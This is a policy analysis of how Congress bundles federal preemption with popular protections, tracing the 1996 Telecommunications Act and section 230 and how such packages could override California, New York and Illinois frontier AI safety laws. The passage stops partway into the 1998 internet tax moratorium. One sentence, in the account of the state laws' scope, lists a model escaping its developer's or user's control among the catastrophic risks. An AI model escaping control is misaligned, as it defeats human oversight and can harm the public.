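# Popular protections bundled with federal preemption, and the effect on frontier AI safety rules

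## What preemption and bundling are, and which frontier AI rules are at stake

In the United States, Congress and the states can often regulate the same business. When their laws conflict, the federal law prevails, which is called preemption. Companies that sell nationwide usually favor preemption because one federal rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones. State officials usually oppose it, as do groups that have won strict state rules. Congress has often overcome that opposition by bundling, which means putting preemption, or the deregulation of an industry, in the same bill as a protection that few members want to vote against, such as a measure for children or for privacy. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is an early example from the internet era. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress and the White House proposed similar packages for artificial intelligence. Those packages threatened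 the first American laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems, which the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed between September 2025 and July 2026.

### How federal law overrides state law

Congress can override state law by explicitly saying so in a statute, which is called express preemption. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from making laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Supreme Court held that this clause blocked a state from enforcing its own guidelines for fare advertisements, according to *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer from the Congressional Research Service. Airlines can therefore run the same fare advertisement in every state.

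The reach of such a clause depends on its wording. "Related to" is very broad, and includes state laws that merely refer to the federal subject or have a real connection with it. "Covering", the word in the Federal Railroad Safety Act, is narrower. In a Supreme Court case under that Act about a crash at a level crossing, the plaintiff argued that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices. The Court threw out the speed claim because federal regulations already set maximum train speeds, but it let the other claim go ahead because the regulations did not cover the warning devices at that crossing. Under this approach, called subject-matter preemption, federal law displaces state law only on the topics it regulates itself.

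The federal rule on train speeds is a ceiling, since states cannot require slower trains. The federal minimum wage is a floor. The wage law contains a savings clause, a passage that keeps named kinds of state law in force, so states and cities may set a higher minimum, and many do. Employers must then pay the higher local wage, even if they already meet the federal minimum.

Preemption can also happen without a preemption clause. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. Generic drugs are an example of the first situation. Federal law requires their labels to match the brand-name drug's, so the Court held that patients could not sue the makers under state law for failing to print a stronger warning, even though the makers could have asked federal regulators to change the label. In a few areas,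 such as nuclear safety, the Court has found that federal law occupies the whole field and leaves the states no room to regulate.

A savings clause does not always prevent this. In the 1980s a federal standard let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints. A driver hurt in a 1987 Honda without an airbag sued under local law, and the federal car safety statute expressly preserved such lawsuits. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked the suit anyway, because a duty to install airbags would have frustrated the federal plan for a gradual, mixed introduction. According to a Duke University guide to preemption (2022), the effect of a savings clause depends on its particular wording. The AI proposals have the same problem. The White House's framework of March 2026 would spare state "laws of general applicability", but *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*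 (Kraus, 2026) notes that the phrase may protect only laws that do not single out AI. States also cannot count on judges to resolve doubts in their favor. The Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law, but a 2016 decision cast doubt on that presumption where a statute has an express preemption clause, and lower courts have disagreed about it since.

A moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing certain state laws for a set number of years. In the most familiar example, Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years in 1998, renewed the ban several times, and made it permanent in 2016, so a temporary moratorium can become permanent. The AI version was much broader. A clause in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all their AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026),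 in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the clause strained the constitutional limits on preemption, because it would have shut states out whether or not their laws conflicted with any federal rule. Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures, so a preemption clause has to work by giving private parties a federal right or duty. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because the federal clause preempting state airline rules also removed them to leave companies freer, and the Court has accepted that clause as giving airlines a federal right.

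### How separate measures come to share a bill

The Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994 dealt mainly with aviation, but it also barred states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies. To keep cigarettes from minors, Maine required tobacco sellers to use delivery companies that checked who was receiving the package. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that the act preempted this requirement because it regulated a trucking service, an effect that few members of Congress can have foreseen when they voted for the bill.

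Congress can combine measures in one bill in several ways. Members can add a measure through a floor amendment, which they vote on while the whole chamber is debating the bill. The House normally requires an amendment to concern the bill's subject, though it can waive that rule, and the Senate usually has no such requirement. The Senate attached its online indecency rules to the 1996 telecommunications bill this way. If the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, they can appoint members to a conference, which writes a single text. Each chamber then votes yes or no on that text and cannot amend it, so anything the negotiators add or leave out is very hard to reverse. Party leaders now often negotiate the text among themselves instead of holding a formal conference, with much the same effect.

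An omnibus bill combines many bills into one, most often the year's spending bills. The internet tax moratorium became law as part of an omnibus bill in October 1998. A must-pass bill is one that Congress passes nearly every year because the consequences of failing to do so are too serious. The usual example is the defense authorization act, which sets military policy, and sponsors of stalled measures compete to attach them to the act. The 2025 AI moratorium was in a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation bills are not annual, but they are attractive because the Senate can pass them by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate.

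A member who dislikes one part of a bundle may still vote for the whole, if the part that the member wants matters more. Take a chamber of 100 members and two measures, a protection and a preemption clause, and suppose that each member weighs them on a simple scale:

| Members | Number | Value of the protection | Value of preemption | Value of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care most about the protection | 35 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
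| Care most about preemption | 30 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Oppose both | 35 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In separate votes, the protection fails 35 to 65 and preemption fails 30 to 70. Bundled, they pass 65 to 35. The result depends on how strongly members feel about each measure. If the 35 who care most about the protection valued preemption at −4 instead of −1, the package would be worth −1 to them and would fail with only 30 votes.

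Bundling preemption with a popular protection can make preemption easier to pass. Suppose 80 of 100 senators would vote for a child safety measure by itself and 40 want preemption. If those 40 will accept the child safety measure, the sponsors of preemption need only 11 of the other 60 senators for a majority, or 20 to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Supporters of child safety gain no votes from the bundle, since they already had 80, but they may have to accept it to get a vote at all, because the leaders who decide what reaches the floor can decline to schedule the protection alone.

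Child safety in particular keeps coming up in talks about AI for the same reason. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary by a researcher on AI law, Bullock (2026) considers the reverse trade, in which a federal bill has good rules on catastrophic risk and nothing on child safety, but preempts state law broadly enough to endanger state child safety laws. Bullock thinks this makes no political sense, because those state laws have powerful supporters and the bill offers those supporters nothing.

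### The frontier AI rules that the states have passed

Frontier AI provisions are rules for the developers of the most capable models. Bullock describes the three kinds that legislatures have mostly worked with. Transparency rules require a company to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and handles catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. Incident reporting rules require it to tell the government about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model. Under audit rules, an outsider checks that the company does what it has promised. Stricter provisions would require a model to pass safety tests before release, or let an official block the release.

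The three state laws have nearly the same scope. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

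California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and is the only one of the three in force as of December 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, its protections against theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

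SB 53 leaves companies to write their own safety rules and then makes those rules enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its weakness is that a company can promise very little. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53's more modest aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy.

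The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that an amendment removed the requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators revise it, and most of the revisions brought it closer to California's law. The final text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is still stricter than California's law in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

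Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA) on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. Illinois gave no agency a general power to set auditing standards that might prevent this.

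| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AISMA (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No; starts 1 January 2027 | No; starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
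| General power to write further rules | No | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws requires a model to pass a safety test before release or lets an official block a release on safety grounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regards them as a de facto national standard because the developers they cover operate in all three states. According to Moses, Newsom told California's agencies in September 2026 to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and emergency shutdown. A preemption clause that reaches future laws would therefore block any laws that result, as well as these three.

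All three state laws also let a developer meet the incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state recognizes that rule. In Illinois, the federal rule must also include comparable audits. Congress could therefore set a national standard and spare companies duplicate reports without preempting state law. California and Illinois also preempt local regulation. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois's AISMA reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

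### How to tell strengthening from crowding out

Claims that a popular measure "helps" or "distracts from" stricter rules are too vague to check, so more specific tests are needed. A bundle strengthens frontier AI rules if it becomes law and gives developers a new enforceable duty, or makes an existing one stricter, without removing an equal or stricter duty in exchange. It crowds them out if a stricter duty ends, is narrowed or stalls, and there is evidence that the bundle was the reason. That duty may have been in force already or in a bill with real prospects, such as one that had passed a committee. Good evidence would be the text of a preemption clause, a deletion during negotiations, or a sponsor's account of the trade. Timing alone is weak evidence, because most bills fail anyway.

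A bundle that protects children may leave frontier AI rules unchanged. A bundle can also strengthen some frontier rules and weaken others, for example by replacing three state laws with one federal law that is stricter on audits and weaker on incident reports. Judging such a law requires comparing it with the state laws duty by duty. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, transparency and incidents only where it supplies robust federal rules on the same subjects. This test is demanding but fair, and anyone can apply it by reading the state and federal texts side by side.

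The bundles that Congress has considered since 1996 concern very different industries. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What did the law protect, and could anyone enforce the protection?
2. What did it preempt or deregulate, and when? Preemption may start on the day of signing while the protection waits years for an agency to write rules.
3. What happened to the stricter requirement? A state may already have had one, or a tougher bill may have been competing with the bundle.
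4. What was still standing ten years later, or is standing today if the law is younger than that?

The fourth question matters because courts may strike down one part of a law and leave the rest in force, a rule known as severability. A protection that restricts speech is much easier to challenge under the Constitution than the deregulation of an industry, so members who voted for a package because of its protection can end up, a year or two later, with only the part they disliked.

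## 1995 to 1997: child protection and deregulation in the Telecommunications Act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was the first major rewrite of American communications law since 1934. It opened the telephone and cable markets to competition and made it a crime to expose children to indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in June 1997, less than 17 months after President Bill Clinton signed the Act. The deregulation stayed in force, as did section 230 of the Act, which protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Opponents of preemption for AI now cite section 230 as a mistake that Congress is about to repeat. Whether they are right depends partly on how section 230 ended up in the same law as the indecency ban.

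### What the Act deregulated, and where it overrode the states

Before 1996 most Americans could buy local phone service from only one company, often one of the regional Bell companies that the breakup of AT&T had created. The court settlement behind the breakup kept the Bell companies out of most long-distance service. The Act required them to connect rivals to their networks, sell rivals services at wholesale prices and let customers keep their phone numbers when they changed company. In return, a Bell company that had met a checklist of such steps could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to sell long-distance service in its own region. The FCC had six months to write the detailed rules on connection, according to the bill summary in Voteview's *Key Vote 104th Congress > House > Vote 891*.

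Cable companies and broadcasters gave up much less. Representative Anthony Beilenson listed their gains in a speech on the day of the final House vote (Congressional Record, 1996). The Act ended regulation of all cable prices except those for basic service by 1999, and did so immediately for most small cable systems. It also raised the share of the national audience that one company's television stations could reach from 25 to 35 percent, and removed the national limit on radio station ownership.

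States had long regulated local phone service. Section 253 of the Act overrides state and local rules that prohibit a company from offering telecommunications service or have that effect. States may still make rules on safety, service quality, consumer rights and affordable service for everyone, as long as the rules treat competitors alike. In June 1995 the Senate debated who should decide whether a local rule was a barrier. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a former mayor of San Francisco, asked in the Congressional Record whether a small city would have to send lawyers to the FCC in Washington to defend an order to put cables underground. The national associations of governors, state legislators, counties, cities and mayors backed her amendment to remove the FCC's power to override local rules. Senator Slade Gorton objected that some 150 district courts would give different answers. He proposed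 that the FCC keep its power over barriers to competition and leave disputes about the use of streets to the local federal courts. The Senate accepted Gorton's version without opposition, and it became law.

Mobile phone towers caused a similar fight. The House bill would have let the FCC override local zoning decisions on their placement, and the House Rules Committee refused, by 6 votes to 5, to allow a floor vote on an amendment against this (U.S. House of Representatives, *Providing for the Consideration of H.R. 1555, the Communications Act of 1995*). The final text, section 332(c)(7), left most of the power with localities. They decide where towers go, but they cannot shut out mobile service altogether, discriminate unreasonably between companies, or refuse a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet FCC limits. The emissions rule is therefore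 a federal ceiling on a safety standard.

The Act also contained a small moratorium on state telephone rules. By June 1995 ten states required dialing parity, and thirteen more were considering it. Dialing parity lets customers make regional toll calls through a rival company without dialing extra digits. The Act stopped states from ordering a Bell company to offer it until the company entered the long-distance market or three years had passed. States that had issued their orders by 19 December 1995 were exempt. The Act also made dialing parity a federal requirement for each Bell company once it entered the long-distance market.

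Section 230(e)(3) is much vaguer. It lets states enforce laws "consistent with this section" and bars liability under inconsistent state or local laws, so what it preempts depends on how widely courts read the rest of section 230. The mayors and governors who fought over streets and towers were defending specific local powers. In 1995, section 230 did not threaten any power that specific, and its supporters presented it as a way to help parents.

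### How the indecency ban got into the bill

Senator James Exon, a Democrat from Nebraska, introduced the Communications Decency Act in February 1995. Larry Pressler, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, left it out of his draft of the telecommunications bill. When Exon offered his text as an amendment in committee in March, Pressler moved to table it, which would have killed it. The committee voted Pressler down and then approved the amendment by voice vote. This account of the committee votes comes from *Section 230* (Cox 2022), a history by the former Republican congressman who wrote section 230 with Ron Wyden.

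Meeks (1995), a journalist who covered the committee meeting, reported that an online petition against the ban, with more than 100,000 signatures, had reached Pressler the day before. As a concession, Exon had dropped liability for companies that merely carried a message, so only the sender would face prosecution. In Meeks's view, the amendment still left opponents worse off, because they could no longer fight the ban as a separate bill. It was now part of a package that the whole telecommunications industry wanted.

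On 14 June 1995 the full Senate took up a revised version, which Exon sponsored with Senator Dan Coats. Exon opened by reading a prayer by the Senate chaplain about pornography on the "information superhighway". He kept a "blue book" of images printed from the internet at his desk and invited colleagues to look at it. He argued that the laws on obscene, indecent and harassing phone calls and mail should apply to computers too. Senator Patrick Leahy, a former prosecutor, wanted the Justice Department to study first whether the existing laws were adequate. He pointed out that under Exon's text a person who answered an annoying email with a four-letter word could go to prison for two years, while the same word over the phone was legal.

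After a debate limited to two hours, the Senate adopted Exon's amendment by 84 votes to 16. Cox thinks senators feared looking weak on pornography on television. He also cites Cannon's (1996) finding, in *The Legislative History of Senator Exon's Communications Decency Act*, that 52 percent of the senators who voted for the ban had no internet connection. Cox led the opposition in the House and is not neutral, but choosing between banning indecency and studying it was awkward for any senator facing reelection.

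### The House alternative, and a conference that kept both

Cox and Wyden, then a Democratic congressman from Oregon, wrote their bill in response to Exon's and to two court decisions in New York. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for defamatory posts because it did not review what users wrote. In May 1995 a state court reached the opposite result for its competitor Prodigy, which published content guidelines and removed offensive posts. The court reasoned that this control made Prodigy a publisher, so an investment firm could pursue it for $200 million over a user's claim that the firm was run by crooks. Together, the rulings meant that an online service took on more legal risk if it moderated what users posted.

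The amendment protected services that screened out offensive material, and it declared that the United States did not want federal regulation of internet content. On 4 August 1995 the House allotted twenty minutes to debate it. The Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995) shows that nobody responded when the chairman asked for opponents, and Wyden took the ten minutes set aside for them. Wyden had brought filtering software to show that parents could already block pornography. Representative Zoe Lofgren compared Exon's approach to making the mailman liable for what is inside a plain brown envelope. The House passed the amendment by 420 votes to 4.

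The House then passed a telecommunications bill that contained both the Cox-Wyden amendment, an alternative to an indecency ban, and an indecency ban from Representative Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. Cox writes that the bill passed with the Cox-Wyden amendment "and without Exon", which is true of Exon's own text but leaves out Hyde's ban. In October Senator Russ Feingold urged the negotiators to drop both Exon's and Hyde's provisions. According to the Congressional Record (1995), he told the Senate that both chambers' bills prohibited indecent speech.

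Hyde's side won narrowly in the conference. In early December, the House negotiators had to choose between a proposal by Hyde and a milder one by Representative Rick White, according to an alert issued at the time by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). Representative Bob Goodlatte, who had spoken for Cox-Wyden in August, offered a compromise that replaced a "harmful to minors" standard with "indecency". The negotiators approved the indecency standard by 17 votes to 16, according to Representative Nancy Pelosi, who blamed lobbying by the Christian Coalition. Indecency is a much broader standard that can cover material with serious artistic or medical value, which a harmful-to-minors rule usually exempts. The narrower wording might not have saved the ban, though, since Congress used it in a 1998 law that the courts also blocked.

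Cox explains the outcome differently. He says the Senate negotiators would not ask 84 colleagues to reverse a recorded vote on pornography, so they accepted section 230 on condition that Exon's ban stayed too. The House negotiators, in his account, agreed because they were politicians too. Cox calls this "logrolling at its best" and describes the ban as a problem only for the Senate, but the 17 to 16 vote suggests that it was also a problem for the House. Time's *Muzzling the Internet*, published that December, reported that the conference had all but approved the ban in a rush to finish the telecommunications bill before Christmas.

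The House voted on the final text on 1 February 1996, after waiving the rule that gives members three days to read a conference report. Representative Patricia Schroeder, one of the negotiators, said she had received the full bill at 7:40 that morning. She had found a clause extending to the internet an old law against sending information about abortion. Hyde assured the House that the drafters had not intended this. Because the text was a conference report, members had to accept or reject the clause along with the rest of the bill.

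The official roll call shows a House vote of 414 to 16, with four members not voting. The section 230 timeline from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives 414 to 4, and seems to have counted the absentees as the opponents. All 236 Republicans who voted were in favor, and the opponents were 15 Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. The Senate agreed the same day by 91 votes to 5. Clinton signed the Act on 8 February and predicted that the courts would find the indecency rules unconstitutional.

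### Did child protection carry the deregulation?

The Telecommunications Act is sometimes described as a bundle in which child protection made the deregulation hard to oppose. The votes on the telecommunications bill as a whole give that idea little support:

| Vote | Yes | No | Online indecency ban in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1994 (an earlier bill) | 423 | 5 | No |
| Senate Commerce Committee, March 1995 | 17 | 2 | Yes, Exon's |
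| Senate, June 1995 | 81 | 18 | Yes, Exon's |
| House, August 1995 | 305 | 117 | Yes, Hyde's |
| House, February 1996 | 414 | 16 | Yes |
| Senate, February 1996 | 91 | 5 | Yes |

The 1994 vote, recorded in ProPublica's *House Vote 292*, is the most telling comparison, because that year's bill had no ban on online indecency and won nine more votes than the final Act did. Representative John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House Commerce Committee, called the 1994 bill "almost identical" to the Act in language and substance. Exon told the Senate in June 1995 that the telecommunications bill was not very different from the previous year's, according to the Congressional Record.

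The weak point in this reading is the August 1995 House vote, when 117 members opposed the bill. Democrats split 97 for and 98 against, as ProPublica's *House Vote 635* shows. Most of the opponents voted yes six months later. One of them, Representative Glenn Poshard, praised the V-chip, a device in new television sets that lets parents block programs. But the House had added the V-chip by amendment before the August vote, so he had already voted against a bill that included it. He also said the conference had dealt fairly with cable prices, his main worry. Representative James Sensenbrenner had opposed the bill because it overrode local zoning, and supported it after the conference changed that. Others cited better protection for rural phone customers, slower deregulation of cable and a larger role for the Justice Department. These members changed their votes because the deregulation had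 become milder, and child protection had little to do with it.

The indecency ban was a reason for some members to vote no. Representative Barney Frank attacked the bill as censorship and voted against it, though he also objected to giving broadcasters free use of the airwaves. Pelosi called the ban wrong but voted for the bill because she wanted other provisions in it.

The telecommunications bill therefore carried the indecency ban into law. Pressler had tried to keep the ban out, the House negotiators were divided over it and the president disliked it. As a separate bill, it would have needed a majority in the House and Clinton's signature. Once it was in the Act, members could stop it only by voting down years of work on telephones and cable. The evidence is incomplete, because the 1994 bill died in the Senate despite wide support in the House. Publicity about pornography may have helped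 keep the 1995 bill moving in the Senate. But sponsors who needed child protection to pass their deregulation would probably not have begun by leaving it out.

The evidence is strong for a narrower claim, that section 230 passed because it looked like a better way to protect children. Cox and Wyden called their bill the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, and the heading of its central clause refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening of offensive material. In the House debate, nearly every speaker talked about children, and several mentioned their own. Cox says he decided to write the bill after studying Exon's. Without the alarm about pornography, Congress might eventually have dealt with the Prodigy ruling, but probably not in 1995 and not by 420 votes to 4.

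The speakers discussed the Prodigy ruling and the threat of federal censors, but not which state laws the amendment might displace. Only Representative Ed Markey expressed a reservation. He worried that the amendment restricted other kinds of federal regulation as well as content regulation, and hoped the conference would resolve this. Child protection helped a preemption clause through Congress in this case, but as an argument for the clause rather than a concession to its opponents.

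### What the courts did to each half

A panel of three federal judges in Philadelphia blocked the indecency rules within months of the signing. While the government's appeal was pending, the *Federal Communications Law Journal* published Cannon's history of the ban and invited Senator Exon to reply. Cannon argued that the way Congress had passed the ban helped show that it was unconstitutional and would not work in practice. In *The Communications Decency Act*, Exon (1996) defended the ban as a modest extension of existing law. He argued that it punished only people who knowingly made indecent material available to children and left adults free to see what they liked. Websites could check ages with credit cards or PIN numbers, he wrote, as some already did. He added that courts had accepted the indecency standard for radio, television and the telephone, and that none had used it to ban serious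 art, literature or medical information. He expected the Supreme Court to agree.

Exon was right that the Court had accepted limits on indecency before, but he overstated the precedent supporting the law he used as his model, which covered sexual phone services. The Court had struck down an outright ban on indecent phone messages in 1989, and only lower courts had upheld the milder version that replaced it.

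In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, decided on 26 June 1997, the Court rejected the comparison with broadcasting. Internet users seldom come across indecency by accident, as radio listeners can, and the government had supervised radio for decades but not the internet. The Court also found that most websites and individual users had no affordable way to check ages, so a rule meant to protect children would silence a great deal of speech among adults. Limiting the crime to people who acted "knowingly" did not solve this, because anybody in an open chat room could announce that a 17-year-old was present and force everyone else to speak as if to a child, which the Court called a "heckler's veto". Seven justices joined the opinion. The other two mostly agreed but would have kept the ban for conversations in which an adult knows that everyone else is a minor.

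The opinion quoted Leahy's complaint that the Senate had never held a hearing on the ban, so the haste that had helped Exon in June 1995 weakened the ban's defense in court. Bundling was partly responsible for that haste. Exon's text reached the Senate floor as an amendment to a bill about telephones, after a voice vote in committee, and received two hours of debate. A separate bill would probably have received hearings, which might have led to a narrower ban.

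The Court struck only the parts that it found unconstitutional. It removed the words "or indecent" from one clause, leaving a ban on obscene messages in force, and struck down a second clause on displaying "patently offensive" material to minors. Section 230, which nobody had challenged, remained in force. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes 2024), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes two main parts of its protection. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that removes offensive material in good faith, as Cox and Wyden had promised. Subsection (c)(1) stops courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

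The second of those phrases became the most important because of a case that did not involve children. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, an anonymous America Online (AOL) user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who knew nothing about the posts. Zeran received a stream of abusive calls and death threats. He complained to AOL, which was slow to remove the posts and let new ones appear. He then sued AOL for negligence under state law. His lawyers accepted that AOL was not the publisher of the posts, but argued that it was a distributor, like a bookshop, and that a distributor is liable for defamatory material once it knows what the material contains.

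In November 1997 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Zeran in *Zeran v. America Online*. It held that a company that leaves a post up after a complaint is making a publisher's decision, so a suit over that decision treats the company as a publisher. The court also reasoned that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about, since they could not investigate every case. They would also have a reason not to look at posts, because what they learned might make them liable. That would have brought back the problem Congress had tried to solve after the Prodigy ruling.

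The reasoning is sensible, but it had a very large effect on state law. Once (c)(1) covered companies that knew about harmful posts, (e)(3) blocked most state claims against them, including negligence claims that states had never thought of as internet regulation. Other courts followed *Zeran*, and later decisions applied section 230 to the algorithms that recommend posts. Brannon and Holmes quote a federal appeals judge who wrote in 2019 that section 230 now protected activities "undreamt of in 1996". They also cite Justice Clarence Thomas, who in 2020 considered the courts' reading far broader than the text. Congress has amended section 230 only twice. A 1998 amendment made services tell customers about parental controls, and a 2018 law known as FOSTA allowed some claims over sex trafficking.

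By the end of 1997 the indecency ban, the Act's strictest protection for children, was gone, and Section 230, which had been its gentler alternative, was growing into a broad immunity from state law. Section 230 crowded out the older state-law rule under which a distributor that knew about harmful material could be liable for it. The text of the preemption clause and the court rulings that apply it meet the evidence standard for crowding out. Section 230 did not crowd out the indecency ban, because the conference kept both and the courts struck down the ban under the First Amendment. Few of the 420 House members who voted for Cox-Wyden could have known that the Act would end up with a broad immunity and no indecency ban.

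### Section 230 in the argument over AI

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has made the fullest comparison with AI. In *A New Section 230*, Carson (2025) argued that a federal law blocking state AI rules would repeat the mistake of 1996. He wrote that Section 230 had weakened companies' incentive to design products that were safe for children, let election disinformation spread, and left victims without a remedy. He added that states were starting to act on AI in all three areas and that preemption would stop them.

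*Learning From Section 230*, Carson's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March 2026, sets out two views of what went wrong with the statute. On one view, the immunity in (c)(1) was unnecessary because courts could have worked out fair rules case by case, and only the protection for screening in (c)(2) was worth having. On the other, the statute was defensible but the court in *Zeran* read it too broadly. Carson does not choose between them because he thinks the result was the same. Section 230 became what he calls a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry without settling how. Courts stopped developing rules on liability, states found their laws preempted, and Congress could not agree on a replacement. Carson notes that only 16 percent of Americans had internet access in 1996, so Congress fixed the rule before anyone could know what the industry would become.

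Carson concludes that Congress should not preempt state AI laws unless it replaces them with a real federal framework. His suggestions include liability standards that agencies could revise as the technology changes, independent audits that earn companies some legal protection, and compulsory insurance priced by a system's capability and risk. In 2025 he had also asked for incident reporting and for rules to keep dangerous systems offline, which are closer to the frontier AI provisions that states have begun to pass. He also wants Congress to end section 230 by a set date, a proposal that became part of the AI negotiations in 2026.

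Defenders of section 230 see the same history as a success. Cox argues that without it websites would have faced lawsuits over every restaurant review and hotel complaint, and that businesses built on what users write could not have grown as they did. According to Cox, more than 86 percent of American businesses with websites rely on such content. He also defends the preemption clause, because the Prodigy decision came from a single state court and a network that sends each message through many states would otherwise be subject to many conflicting rules. Cox denies that section 230 gives blanket immunity, since a company that helps create illegal content is still liable and federal criminal law applies in full. He accepts, though, that some courts have protected websites that seemed complicit in crimes.

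Both sides claim more than the history can prove. Cox's figures show how much commerce now depends on user content, but not how it would have grown if companies had been liable only for harmful posts they knew about. Carson cannot show what state courts would have done with that power either, and some of the suits he wishes had gone forward would have faced First Amendment objections even without section 230. The freeze he describes is better documented, because Congress has amended section 230 only twice in thirty years, and one of those amendments was minor.

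The analogy with AI has limits. Section 230 protects a company from liability for what other people wrote, while an AI company trains the model whose output does the harm. Carson uses this difference to argue that section 230 does not cover AI output, and he asks Congress to say so before a court decides otherwise. State frontier laws also differ from Zeran's claim, because duties like those in California's SB 53 apply whether or not anyone has been hurt. A federal law that blocked such duties would remove something more specific than undeveloped liability rules, and the loss would be visible on the day the law took effect.

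Other parts of the 1996 Act support Carson's main condition, that Congress should replace whatever it preempts, better than section 230 does. When Congress stopped states from protecting local phone monopolies, it gave phone companies detailed duties to connect with their rivals and left state commissions to arbitrate the agreements. When it froze new state orders on dialing parity, it exempted the existing ones, set a time limit and put the same duty into federal law. Section 230 took away state remedies and required nothing of the companies it protected. The indecency ban was in the same title of the Act, but it applied to the people who posted material and not to the services that hosted it. Even if the Supreme Court had upheld all of it, the ban would not have replaced the state law that *Zeran* held preempted.

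## 1998 to 2005: privacy, spam, credit and gun laws that paired protection with preemption

Between 1998 and 2005 Congress limited the states in four more packages. Unlike the companies that section 230 protected, the industries accepted some duties in return. An omnibus spending law banned state taxes on internet access, two laws in 2003 dealt with credit reports and spam, and a law in 2005 shielded the gun industry from lawsuits. All the limits on the states are still in force, but the strictest protections considered in those years lapsed or never took effect.

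### 1998: a tax ban with conditions about pornography

Ron Wyden, by then a senator, wanted to stop states and cities from taxing the internet while it was young. His Internet Tax Freedom Act banned taxes on internet access, multiple taxes, where two states tax the same sale and neither gives credit for the other's tax, and discriminatory taxes, which fall more heavily on an online purchase than on the same purchase in a shop. In the Congressional Record's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), Wyden argued that the country had about 30,000 taxing jurisdictions, and that scores of them might be involved if somebody ordered fruit from Oregon through America Online in Virginia, paid with a California bank card and had it sent to a cousin in Boston. His first version had no end date. One Senate committee chose six years, another chose two, and the final law set three. A grandfather clause let thirteen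 states that already taxed internet access continue.

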